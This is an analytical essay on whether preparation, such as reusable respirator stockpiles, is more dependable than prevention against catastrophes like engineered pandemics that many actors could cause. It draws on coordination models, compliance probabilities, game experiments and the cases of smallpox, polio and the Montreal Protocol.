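# Preparing for Catastrophe or Preventing It When Prevention Depends on Many Actors

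## The argument and the terms it uses

Governments can reduce the harm from catastrophes in two broad ways. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe begins. Preparation, or preparedness, is action taken in advance to limit the harm if one does. Balancing the two is harder when many states, companies, laboratories or small groups could each start the catastrophe, because prevention then depends on the conduct of all of them, while a single country or city can prepare by itself. Some argue that preparation is therefore the more dependable investment for catastrophes of this kind.

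Engineered pathogens illustrate the contrast. To rule out a deliberate pandemic, governments would have to stop every group able to build and release a suitable virus. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt forecast in 2022 that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to cause a new pandemic single-handedly. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) point out in *Biosecurity Strategy* that the main treaty in this area, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, has no oversight or enforcement mechanism. The unit that supports the convention has four staff and a budget of $2.2 million a year. The Soviet Union signed the convention and ran a weapons programme with tens of thousands of scientists for two decades afterwards.

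A city of one million people that wants to keep its nurses, water engineers and power-plant operators at work during such a pandemic could stock reusable respirators, which are tight-fitting masks with replaceable filters. The city council could order them without anyone else's approval. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* estimates that the United States has about 50 million essential workers, roughly one resident in seven, and puts the price of a respirator at $20 to $40. At that ratio, the city would need about 150,000 respirators, costing $3 million to $6 million. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) urged the US government to begin with 200,000, more than the city would need, at a cost of about $10 million.

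### Prevention, response and resilience

Preparation covers response and resilience. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg treat prevention, response and resilience as successive layers of defence. They multiply the chances of a threat getting past each layer to get the chance that it causes extinction. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to occur. Response makes a catastrophe, once begun, less likely to grow into a severe global one. Resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to end in extinction. More generally, resilience means the capacity to withstand a catastrophe and recover from it.

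Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a terrorist group that releases an engineered virus. Arresting the group beforehand is prevention. Detecting the outbreak early and slowing its spread is response. Self-sufficient communities that the virus never reaches provide resilience. They concede that the boundaries between these categories are not sharp. For example, the city's respirators slow transmission, which is response, but they also keep the waterworks staffed, which is closer to resilience. The timing of the work does not determine its category either. Respirators that a city buys ten years ahead still count as preparation because they do nothing to stop the release.

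Economists make a similar distinction in different terms. In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, Ehrlich and Becker (1972) introduced the distinction between self-protection, spending that lowers the probability of a loss, and self-insurance, spending that lowers the size of the loss. Neither involves an insurance policy. In *Secure or Insure?*, a study of computer security, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang give a firewall as an example of self-protection and regular backups as an example of self-insurance; disconnecting a computer from the network does both. In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) apply both terms to countries and their security.

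Whether a measure is what economists call self-protection or self-insurance depends on which loss is meant. For a nurse, a respirator is self-protection because it lowers the chance of infection. For a city facing a pandemic that someone else may start, the same respirator is self-insurance because it reduces the city's losses without making the pandemic less likely. The relevant loss here is the catastrophe itself, so prevention corresponds to self-protection and preparation to self-insurance.

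Grossklags and colleagues also make an assumption on which much of the case for preparation depends. In their model, all users of a network share one level of protection, which may depend on what every other user does. Self-insurance works for whoever buys it, whatever the others do, as when a backup restores one user's files even if other users had no firewalls.

### Three ways in which contributions add up

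Economists call protection that everyone shares a public good, because nobody can be excluded from the benefit and one party's use of it leaves no less for the rest. Public goods differ in how individual contributions combine, a distinction that Grossklags and colleagues trace to the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, gives an international example of each kind.

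Polio eradication is a weakest-link good, meaning that whoever contributes least sets the level for everyone. The disease persists if the virus still circulates in a single country. An asteroid deflection system is a best-shot good, whose level depends on whoever contributes most. One capable country can build it and protect all the others. Slowing climate change is an aggregate-effort good, whose level depends on the sum of contributions. Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter, as Anomaly notes, so the effort can succeed without them.

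Preventing a deliberate pandemic is close to the weakest-link end. If a hundred groups could release a virus, restraining ninety-nine of them does not protect against the hundredth. In climate policy, by contrast, large numbers of people must change their behaviour, but no small group can undo the result alone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make a related distinction between risks that a few people can trigger and risks that require very many, with a rough boundary between a hundred thousand and a million people. The case for preparation is strongest where a few people could trigger the catastrophe and many such small groups exist.

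### The argument in four steps

With these terms the argument can run as follows.

1. Preventing this kind of catastrophe requires every actor able to cause it to hold back.
2. Universal restraint of that sort is unlikely, or fragile where it exists.
3. Useful preparation does not require it.
4. Preparation is therefore more dependable than prevention.

Ruling out a catastrophe requires restraint from everyone able to cause it. Making one rarer or delaying it also counts as prevention, and the requirement applies much less there. Esvelt expects tens of thousands of people to acquire the capability but still wants to delay the development and misuse of pandemic agents, while also building the means to detect them and to prevent nearly all infections. The argument's first step is plausible as a claim about ruling a catastrophe out, but false if read as "prevention is worthless unless complete."

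The Soviet programme is strong evidence that universal restraint is unlikely, because it shows that signing a treaty does not secure restraint. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, is evidence against this view, since most states joined it. Anomaly reports Barrett's explanation that the treaty imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out once enough others had signed, and adds that cheap substitutes for the chemicals made joining easier. Such sanctions work on states because states trade, but they would not work on a terrorist cell, which has no exports. The pessimism is therefore better founded for small groups than for governments.

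The third step depends on the word "useful". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated that a donor could cover all of Norway with respirators for about $50 million and end pandemics there. That is about nine dollars for each of Norway's five and a half million people. It would buy a $50 respirator for a million critical workers, but it would cover everyone only at the lowest prices some overseas manufacturers quote. Even the smaller purchase would be useful, and Norway could make it without consulting anyone. But "no more pandemics" is a much stronger result than the third step needs, and a budget of $50 million does not support it.

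People who work on such stockpiles mostly don't endorse the strongest form of the conclusion. *The Four Pillars* (2025), which sets out the Open Philanthropy team's plan against engineered pathogens, calls prevention a top priority for humanity and presents respirators and the other measures as a backup in case prevention fails. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on all the layers of defence when the budget is large enough.

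Two objections to preparation recur. The first is false confidence, meaning that people may overestimate how well preparations protect them and act on that belief. The second is crowding out, meaning that preparation draws money, effort or political support away from prevention.

### What "more dependable" can mean

The conclusion combines three claims that need different evidence: that governments and firms are more likely to carry out preparation, that preparation is more likely to work once they have done so, and that it is better value, meaning that it averts more expected harm for the same money. One of these claims can be true without the others, as protective equipment shows. *The Four Pillars* estimates that a surgical mask costs a few cents and cuts the wearer's exposure by a factor of less than ten, while a sealed suit with its own air supply costs $2,000 to $10,000 and cuts exposure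 by a factor of about a million. Any city can buy plenty of masks, but suits for 150,000 essential workers would cost at least $300 million, so a city is less likely to buy the more effective item.

The four steps only partly support the claim about carrying out preparation. They establish that one government can act alone, but not that it will, and the American record is discouraging. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the national stockpile held about 540 million disposable masks in 2022, just over ten days' supply for 50 million essential workers at one mask a day, and that many states had begun to discard stocks bought in 2020 as they expired. Snyder-Beattie at first attributed the shortage of masks during COVID-19 to expired stock with broken elastic, then corrected this, saying the main problem was that the national stockpile had never held enough to cover essential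 workers. BlueDot Impact's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* proposes a campaign of two to three years to persuade a single government to fund a stockpile and keep rotating it so that it does not expire. Preparation does not require universal agreement, but it still requires one government to pay attention for a long time, including years in which no catastrophe occurs.

Whether preparation works is mainly a technical question. A good reusable respirator filters out about 99% of incoming particles. If it also filters exhaled breath, and everyone wears one, *The Four Pillars* calculates a ten-thousandfold reduction in exposure between two people, which might be enough to stop person-to-person transmission even of an unknown pathogen. The calculation assumes that people wear the masks properly and have clean places to eat and sleep. *The Four Pillars* is less confident about mirror bacteria,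 hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Such bacteria could persist in soil and dust and infect people from there, and filtering exhaled breath would not reduce that exposure. How well these defences work does not depend on how many actors could make or release the pathogen.

Claims about value are the hardest to support, and the available figures often compare the wrong things. The National Academies' *Reusable Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care* (2019) estimates that a pandemic stockpile for health care in a population of one million would cost $74,000 to $127,000 a year with reusable respirators and $512,000 to $1,001,000 with disposable ones. The Federation of American Scientists compares about $3 per worker per year for reusable respirators with the $340 a day that an infected employee can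 cost. Both comparisons favour reusable respirators, the first over disposable ones and the second over sick leave, but neither compares them with spending on prevention. Some prevention is also cheap. The yearly budget of the unit supporting the Biological Weapons Convention is below the lowest estimate for equipping one city's essential workers. Prices alone can't show whether preparation or prevention is better value. That also depends on how likely the catastrophe is, how much harm each measure averts and what the next dollar would achieve on each side.

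### Wildavsky's earlier version

The dispute predates the worry about engineered viruses. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that a society usually gains more safety by learning to recover from errors than by trying to prevent them. In the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, he defined anticipation as control by a central mind that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. He defined resilience as the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they appear, and to learn from them. For example, banning the sale of certain drugs is anticipation, while having an inventive drug industry that can respond to new diseases is resilience. His sense of resilience is broader than that of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues because it includes what they call response.

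Wildavsky preferred resilience because of uncertainty. He argued that anticipation is the better strategy only if the authorities know what will go wrong, when, how to stop it and how much of the remedy to apply, and then act on what they know. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book, summarises his rule as preferring anticipation when change is predictable and much is known about what to do, and leaning towards resilience when either condition is missing.

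Unlike Wildavsky's argument from uncertainty, the argument from many actors would hold even if everyone knew exactly which virus to fear, because knowing about a danger does not make every group refrain from causing it. In biosecurity, the two arguments reinforce each other. *The Four Pillars* rejects listing dangerous pathogens and preparing a drug for each, on the ground that no list would be complete against a creative adversary. It prefers barriers that work against anything a person might inhale. Wildavsky's point about uncertainty therefore also applies to choosing how to prepare. Stockpiling one vaccine against one predicted virus is preparation, but it requires much of the foresight that Wildavsky thought people rarely have.

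Short was critical of the book as a whole but agreed with Wildavsky about biotechnology, the subject of a separate article Wildavsky published in 1988. In Short's view, large-scale advances in the field were probably impossible to prevent and nobody could foresee with any certainty what problems they would bring, so it was better to cope with problems as they arose than to restrict the field rigidly. Elsewhere Short thought the preference for resilience went too far. Governments that monitored public health were practising anticipation, and their monitoring improved the ability to respond. Backups add safety only if they do not fail together with the thing they back up. Wildavsky stated this condition, and Short considered it critical for large, tightly connected systems. Short also thought that damage to the biosphere might pass a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible.

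That last worry matters most for catastrophes. Wildavsky thought that organisms and organisations can hardly become resilient without experiencing adversity, and he proposed gaining that experience by sampling the unknown in small doses. A society cannot sample a global pandemic in a small dose, and it may not get a second attempt. Wildavsky did accept that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, so his book supports the modern argument less than its general preference for resilience would suggest.

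## Why prevention gets harder as more actors must comply

Suppose that ruling out a catastrophe requires n actors to obey some restriction, and that each obeys it with probability q, independently of the others. Two actors then both comply with probability q × q, and all n with probability q^n. If each of 195 states, roughly the number in the world, is 99% reliable, the chance that all comply is 0.99^195, or about 14%. At 99.9% each, the chance rises to about 82%. To reach 90%, each state would have to be about 99.95% reliable.

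Prevention also has to succeed every year, so the probabilities multiply across years as they do across states. If 195 states each have a 99.9% chance of complying in any given year, independently of the year before, the chance of ten years without a violation is about 14%. That is about the same as the chance of one year without a violation if each state has a 99% chance of complying. Even a system with a 99% chance of avoiding any violation each year has only a 61% chance of doing so for fifty years and a 37% chance for a hundred.

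The expected number of violators, n × (1 − q), is a quick way to judge such cases. With 195 states, it is about two at 99% reliability and about 0.2 at 99.9%. When this number is small, halving each state's failure rate roughly halves the chance of at least one violation. Halving the rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, for example, cuts that chance from 18% to 9%. Halving it from 1% to 0.5% cuts the chance only from 86% to 62%, although it still roughly doubles the expected wait before the first violation.

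The formula assumes that actors decide independently and that q doesn't depend on the number of actors. Both assumptions can fail in ways that help or hurt prevention.

### Mistakes by well-meaning actors

An actor can break a restriction because it believes that doing so is best for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, so the group acts more often than it should. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

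In their model, N agents each estimate the value of an initiative and go ahead if the estimate is positive. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the initiative is harmful and each agent has probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the earlier formula with 1 − p in place of q. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each agent wrongly judges the initiative beneficial about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then about 50% with four agents and about 97% with twenty.

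The same problem can stop good initiatives that need everyone's consent. If a treaty takes effect only once every signatory has ratified it, the most pessimistic signatory decides whether it does. Actors who try to prevent a catastrophe by unanimous agreement therefore face the problem twice, since one overcautious state can block the agreement and, if it does take effect, one overconfident state can still break it.

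Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents pool their information, put the question to a majority vote or defer to an existing institution. Each agent can also correct for the curse privately, by estimating the initiative's value as if everyone else had judged it worse. In one version of the model, each agent in a group of two should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each agent in a group of four only if its estimate exceeds 1. Agents who make this correction therefore become more cautious as the group grows, so q rises with n. American microbiologists showed collective restraint of this kind in 1974, when they suspended recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

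Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the theory but doubted how often it matters in practice. Most cities could afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the stratosphere, yet he thought it very unlikely that one would do so over the world's objections. International negotiation already makes governments share information and compare estimates. He considered the curse serious where such institutions are missing: for very rare disasters, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies. Engineered pathogens arguably meet all three descriptions, so his reply does little to reduce concern about them. A better reason for caution about the model is that its 16% error rate comes from an assumption about the size of the errors, not from data. Scientists who share training and evidence will also tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance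 that only one of them goes ahead.

### People who want to cause destruction

The remedies for the curse work only on people who care about the common good. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered people who don't, and asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom argued that if bombs had been easy to make, hundreds of people would probably each have destroyed a city.

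Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably intercept individuals or small groups who plan illegal acts, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

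The danger depends on how many members of the residual also have the means. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. At one in a million, the residual would include over 8,000 people worldwide. If 30,000 people were able to start a pandemic, which is within the range Esvelt forecast, there would be about a 3% chance that even one of them belonged to it. If ten million people had the ability, the expected number would be ten. On these figures, the spread of the capability from tens of thousands of specialists to millions of ordinary users matters far more than its first appearance.

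The 3% estimate is probably too low, because Bostrom offers one in a million as a lower bound, new people acquire the skills every year, and a group with apocalyptic aims can recruit or train specialists. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. The whole estimate depends on how common such motives are among skilled biologists, which nobody has measured.

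Reducing the number of destructive people may help less than one would expect. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would cut this kind of risk by perhaps 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be one, hundreds or many thousands. Halving the number of destructive people prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one, and that range covers few of the possibilities when they span several orders of magnitude. If a single attacker is enough, the total has to fall to zero.

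Prevention can be hard even when few actors must comply, if those few have strong reasons to do harm. Bostrom describes a world in which a nuclear power could destroy its rival and survive by striking first. Two states would be enough for disaster, because each would fear that the other was about to strike. In the formula, n is only 2 but q is low.

### Experiments on group size

Even actors who all want the same outcome may fail to reach it if they doubt one another. Economists study this with the minimum-effort game, which John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil first ran as an experiment in 1990. Each member of a group picks a whole number from 1 to 7 without knowing what the others will pick. The higher the group's lowest number, the more everyone earns, but picking a higher number also costs a player more. In the original payoffs, reproduced in *When and Why?* (Devetag and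 Ortmann 2006), a player earned $1.30 if everyone picked 7, $0.70 if everyone picked 1, and $0.10 for picking 7 when someone else picked 1.

If everyone picks the same number, nobody gains by changing only their own choice. Economists call such a set of choices a Nash equilibrium. This game has seven, and the best for everybody is the one where all players pick 7. The only reason to pick a lower number is the fear that someone else will.

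That fear grows with the size of the group, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose each of the other players independently picks 7 with probability q and otherwise picks 1. With the payoffs above, 7 is a better choice than 1 only if the chance that all the others pick 7 exceeds one half. That requires q above 50% in a pair, above 95% in a group of 15, and above 99.6% in a group of 195. A player in a large group can therefore believe that each of the others is very likely to pick 7 and still reasonably pick 1.

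*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects the results of the original experiment and several later versions. The table shows the share of groups whose lowest choice in the fifth round was 7, the best possible, or 1, the worst.

| Players per group | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
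| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Most of the decline happens between two players and six. The largest groups, all from the original experiment, reached the worst outcome by the fourth round and did not recover. This is worse than q^n with a fixed q would predict, because players who saw a low number lowered their own choices in later rounds.

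Weber suspected that large firms and communities manage to coordinate because most of them start small. He tested this idea on groups that grew from two students to twelve, nearly always by one at a time. In nine sessions, newcomers knew the lowest choice in every earlier round. In five of these, the full group of twelve kept its lowest choice at 3 or above for at least two rounds, and three of the five held it at 7. In three other sessions, newcomers knew nothing of the group's history, and the lowest choice had fallen to 1 by the time the group reached eight. It also fell to 1 in all five groups that started with twelve.

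Weber ran few sessions, and when he compared whole sessions the differences were only weakly significant. Growth also failed in some sessions where newcomers knew the history. In a further experiment, participants acting as managers chose how fast to expand their groups. All four expanded too quickly at first and the lowest choice dropped, but two started again, grew more slowly, and built groups of twelve with lowest choices of 6 and 7. Weber offers no remedy for a group that is already large and stuck at a low level. That limits the lesson for global agreements, since the states of the world can't start again as a pair, though they can begin a treaty with a few committed members and admit others later.

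Devetag and Ortmann reviewed the wider literature and concluded that coordination failure is "likely to be the exception rather than the rule", in the laboratory and outside it. Experimenters have overcome it by letting players talk beforehand, making the safe choice less attractive, lowering the cost of picking too high a number, and keeping the same players together. In one experiment, charging players a fixed fee to take part was enough, because players tended to avoid choices certain to lose them money.

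Later evidence is less encouraging about very large groups. *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues, 2023) used a game modelled on a bank run, in which depositors do best if everyone leaves their money in. When leaving it in was risky enough, groups larger than ten settled only on the worse outcome, and the behaviour of groups of ten did not predict this.

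On balance, the experiments support the claim that large groups tend to fail when members cannot communicate and have no good history to rely on, and that organisers can often change those conditions. Governments have diplomats, inspectors and decades of dealings with one another, so they are better placed to coordinate than students who choose numbers without communicating. But every player in these games preferred the best outcome, and none of the remedies would work on a player who wanted the lowest number. The games also gave players no separate way to protect themselves from a low number.

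### Smallpox, polio and the ozone layer

Smallpox eradication is the clearest case of states achieving a weakest-link good. Ruhr-Uni Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides, presents economist Scott Barrett's simple model of it. Each country chooses how many people to vaccinate. While the disease persists abroad, a country does better not to eliminate it completely at home. Once every other country has eliminated it, the last one gains by doing so too, because the world can then stop using a vaccine that is costly and carries risks. As in the minimum-effort game, the model has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and no country wants to leave the good one.

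Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, found that smallpox eradication very nearly failed. Some countries could not eliminate the disease by themselves, so success depended on aid from others, which was hard to raise even though the global benefits exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1. *Smallpox and Global Governance*, a Global Policy essay that draws on his work, reports that donors contributed $98 million and affected countries contributed $200 million. The United States, the largest donor, saves as much on vaccination and health care every 26 days as it contributed. According to the essay, Barrett blamed the shortage of aid on rich countries that each hoped another would pay, and on the lack of any domestic lobby for eradication.

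Smallpox eradication shows that universal compliance is possible, but it is weak evidence that such compliance is likely. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, of which only this one has succeeded. Both superpowers supported the campaign during the Cold War because it served their own interests. No government wanted to keep the disease circulating, and a campaign that missed a village could come back the following year. Someone trying to prevent a deliberate pandemic might face an actor who wants the disease to spread, and might not get a second chance after a failure.

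The campaign against polio shows how long the last few failures can persist. Its planners expected it to take 12 years, but according to *Challenges to global measles eradication*, it was nearing the end of its third decade when that paper appeared. Wild poliovirus remains endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Afghanistan had 42 cases by 23 October 2026, twice the total for all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). The Afghan authorities attributed the rise to the mass return of refugees from Pakistan.

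Pakistan had 31 polio cases in 2025, down from an estimated 20,000 in the early 1990s (Xinhua, *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026*, 2026). In July 2026, when the year's count was three, the World Health Organization saw a "historic opportunity" to end the disease there (Ahmed, *WHO sees ‘historic opportunity’ to end polio in Pakistan*, 2026). By early October the count had reached six, with five of the cases in the province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026*, 2026). Pakistan had run four national vaccination campaigns that year.

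The polio vaccination campaign has spared nearly everyone who would once have caught the disease, but other countries cannot safely stop vaccinating while wild poliovirus circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. A few dozen polio cases leave time for another vaccination round, whereas the first failure to prevent an engineered pandemic could be the catastrophe itself.

The Montreal Protocol shows how a treaty can change its members' incentives. Without such a change, voluntary treaties tend to stay small. In another of Barrett's models that Ruhr-Uni Bochum sets out, each country can spend one unit on a shared problem, and each unit spent gives every country a smaller benefit, b. The number of countries that join is the smallest whole number greater than 1/b. If b is 0.1, eleven countries join, whether the world has 20 countries or 195. With eleven members, each gets back slightly more than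 it spends and knows that the treaty would collapse if it left. A twelfth country would spend 1 to gain 0.1, so it stays out.

The negotiators at Montreal banned trade in the controlled chemicals between members and non-members. In Barrett's model of the ban, a country that joins loses trade with every country still outside, and a country that stays out loses trade with every member. Suppose there are 100 countries, staying out saves a country 20 units, and each lost trading partner costs it one. When 59 others have joined, a country would lose 40 partners by joining and 59 by staying out. The extra 19 units lost by staying out are less than the 20 saved, so it stays out. When 60 others have joined, the difference is 21, so it joins. Past that tipping point, each new member gives the remaining countries more reason to join.

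The ozone layer was also a favourable case. Besides substitute chemicals, *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists a strong scientific consensus and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. Acting alone would have been worthwhile for some influential states. Protecting the ozone layer is also an aggregate-effort good, meaning that the result depends on countries' combined effort, so a few violations do not undo it in the way that one release of a virus might.

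Barrett has been cautious about extending the method. Barrett (2008) warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) concluded in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking trade to a shared problem produces at best a coordination game, in which countries may still fail to coordinate. In the example above, membership that starts at 30 falls back to zero.

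### What changes the calculation

These cases suggest four ways to raise the chance of full compliance above q^n: linking actors' decisions, punishing violators, paying those who cannot or will not comply, and reducing the number of actors whose compliance matters.

If 195 states each comply with 99% probability but always make the same choice, the chance that all comply is 99%, compared with 14% if they choose independently. Real agreements can partly link countries' choices in this way. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes coalitions whose members do more when another country joins and less when one leaves, which rewards joining and punishes leaving. Heal and Kunreuther (2011), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, argue that climate negotiations may have a "tipping set", a small group of countries that would lead all the others to follow if it changed policy. If five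 countries formed such a set and each were 99% reliable, the chance of universal compliance would be about 95%. Dependence can also do harm, as in the minimum-effort game, where one player's low choice led the others to lower theirs.

The chance that all actors comply cannot exceed the chance that the least reliable one does, however closely they follow one another. If 194 states are certain to comply and the last has a 50% chance of complying, the chance that all 195 comply is 50%. Coordination therefore helps most when failures come from doubt or confusion spread across many actors, and it does nothing to stop a single actor determined to defect.

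Punishment and payment both work by making the least reliable actors more likely to comply. The Montreal trade ban penalized countries that stayed out, and the smallpox donors paid for vaccination in countries that could not afford it. Bostrom argues, however, that deterrence is inadequate against the apocalyptic residual, even if every attacker were certain to be caught. States would have to detect and intercept such people's preparations, and he thinks that for the easiest and most destructive technologies this would require surveillance of the whole population. He describes a system in which everyone wears a camera and microphone that software monitors continuously, and acknowledges that it could have very serious downsides.

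Reducing the number of actors who must comply makes prevention less dependent on everyone else's restraint. Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that this can work, because a bomb requires material that few organisations can produce. In biology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA as a service, so that laboratories no longer buy their own synthesis machines. Suppose 30,000 people could each misuse the technology, and each has a 99.99% chance of refraining in a given year. The chance that all of them refrain is about 5%. If they must all order from twenty companies, and each company has a 99.9% chance of avoiding a serious screening lapse that year, the chance that none has a lapse is about 98%. Proposals to control AI chips and access to AI models rely on similar reasoning.

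A chokepoint of this kind works only while there is no way around it. If a cheap machine lets laboratories make the same DNA themselves, the number of actors that must comply goes back from twenty to 30,000. Bostrom expects some dangerous technologies to be usable at first only by specialists in particular laboratories, and to become easier to use over several years. Screening the staff of those laboratories could lower the risk during that period and give governments time to introduce other protections.

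## Why preparation can work without everyone's agreement

In a 2008 study of computer security, Grossklags and colleagues analysed a game much like the minimum-effort game, except that players could also limit their own losses. Each player can buy protection that everyone shares, self-insurance that benefits only the buyer, or neither.

Each of N actors starts with an amount M. An attack occurs with probability p and costs each actor L unless something stops it or reduces the damage. An actor chooses a protection level e and a self-insurance level s, both between 0 and 1. Full protection costs b and full self-insurance costs c. The actor's expected payoff is

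M − pL(1 − s)(1 − H) − be − cs

where H is the shared level of protection. In the weakest-link version of the game, H is the lowest e that any actor chose, so a single actor at 0 leaves the whole group open to attack. The factor (1 − s), by contrast, depends only on the actor's own choice, so an actor with s = 1 loses nothing in an attack.

Suppose the expected loss pL is 20, full protection costs b = 5 and full self-insurance costs c = 10. Nobody gains by protecting more than the least protected actor, so in equilibrium everyone chooses the same level e. Each actor then bears 20(1 − e) in expected losses and pays 5e for protection, which together come to less than the cost of full self-insurance only if e is above two-thirds. Any shared level above two-thirds is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the best is full protection, at 5 each. Full self-insurance by everyone, at 10 each, is also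 a Nash equilibrium. Doing nothing would be an equilibrium only if the expected loss were smaller than both b and c.

Protection equilibria are fragile in large groups. Even if each actor is very unlikely to drop protection, someone in a large enough group almost certainly will. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that in a large group, even the faintest rumour of one defection is enough to make everyone switch to self-insurance.

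### A worked example

Suppose the prices are the same and each of the other actors independently protects fully with probability 0.99 and otherwise not at all. An actor who protects pays 5 and bears an expected loss of 20 × (1 − 0.99^(N − 1)). An actor who self-insures pays 10, and one who does neither expects to lose 20.

| Number of actors | Chance that all the others protect | Expected cost of protecting | Cost of self-insuring |
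|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 6.7 | 10 |
| 29 | 75% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 30 | 75% | 10.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 37% | 17.6 | 10 |
| 195 | 14% | 22.2 | 10 |

Protection is the better choice in groups of up to 29 actors, and self-insurance is better in larger ones. In groups of 139 or more, protection is worse than doing nothing, because the actor pays 5 to prevent a loss that will probably happen anyway.

The largest group in which protection is the better choice depends heavily on how reliable the others are. If each is 99.9% reliable, the limit is 288, which is more than the number of states in the world. At 95%, it is six. These limits assume that an actor takes the others' reliability as given. If all the members of a group of thirty make the same calculation, none of them protects and their reliability falls from 99% to zero.

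Grossklags and Johnson, in *Uncertainty in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, give one explanation for such failures. In their model, one expert understands that a neighbour's weakness endangers everyone, while the other users consider only their own chance of being attacked, which varies at random between 0 and 1. If an attack costs 500 and protection costs 5, an ordinary user skips protection when that chance is below 1%, which is true of one user in a hundred. An expert whose own chance of attack is 4% then faces the choice in the table. The users who skip protection mean no harm, but think their own risk is too small to justify the expense.

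Grossklags and Johnson also consider an expert who knows every other user's chance of attack, and so knows whether anyone will fail to protect. This expert can buy protection when everyone else will protect, and self-insurance otherwise. With the numbers above, this knowledge lowers the expected cost from 6.7 to 5.4 in a group of ten, and from 10 to about 8.2 in a group of a hundred. Reliable inspection is therefore valuable even to an actor who will probably rely on self-insurance.

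### What the model leaves open

When b is below c, universal protection is still cheaper than universal self-insurance. A hundred actors would spend 500 in total if they all protected and 1,000 if they all self-insured. Grossklags and colleagues calculate that a planner able to direct everyone would choose full protection at these prices. Without coordination, the actors would self-insure. That is still a useful fallback, because without it they would expect to lose 2,000 in total.

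The case for private preparation is weaker still when one actor can protect everyone. In the best-shot version of the game, a planner would have one actor spend 5 on protection and the other ninety-nine spend nothing. Asteroid deflection works this way, so countries would waste resources if they all built shelters against an impact that one of them could prevent.

The model also assumes that full self-insurance removes the whole loss, which few preparations do. If self-insurance removed only 80% of the loss, an actor who bought it would pay 10 and still expect to lose 4. Protection would then be the better choice in groups of up to 60, instead of up to 29. If self-insurance removed only half the loss, buying it would be no better than doing nothing.

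The assumption that self-insurance works whatever others do is easiest to defend when people buy supplies in advance, because cities that order masks during an outbreak compete for the same factories' output. The Center for Health Security (2025) reports that most respirators in the US national stockpile are foreign-made and disposable, and that increasing the supply of disposable ones can take months in an emergency. Esvelt adds that a severe pandemic could shut down much of the world's trade, and that governments should therefore also stockpile spare parts for the equipment that supplies food, water and power.

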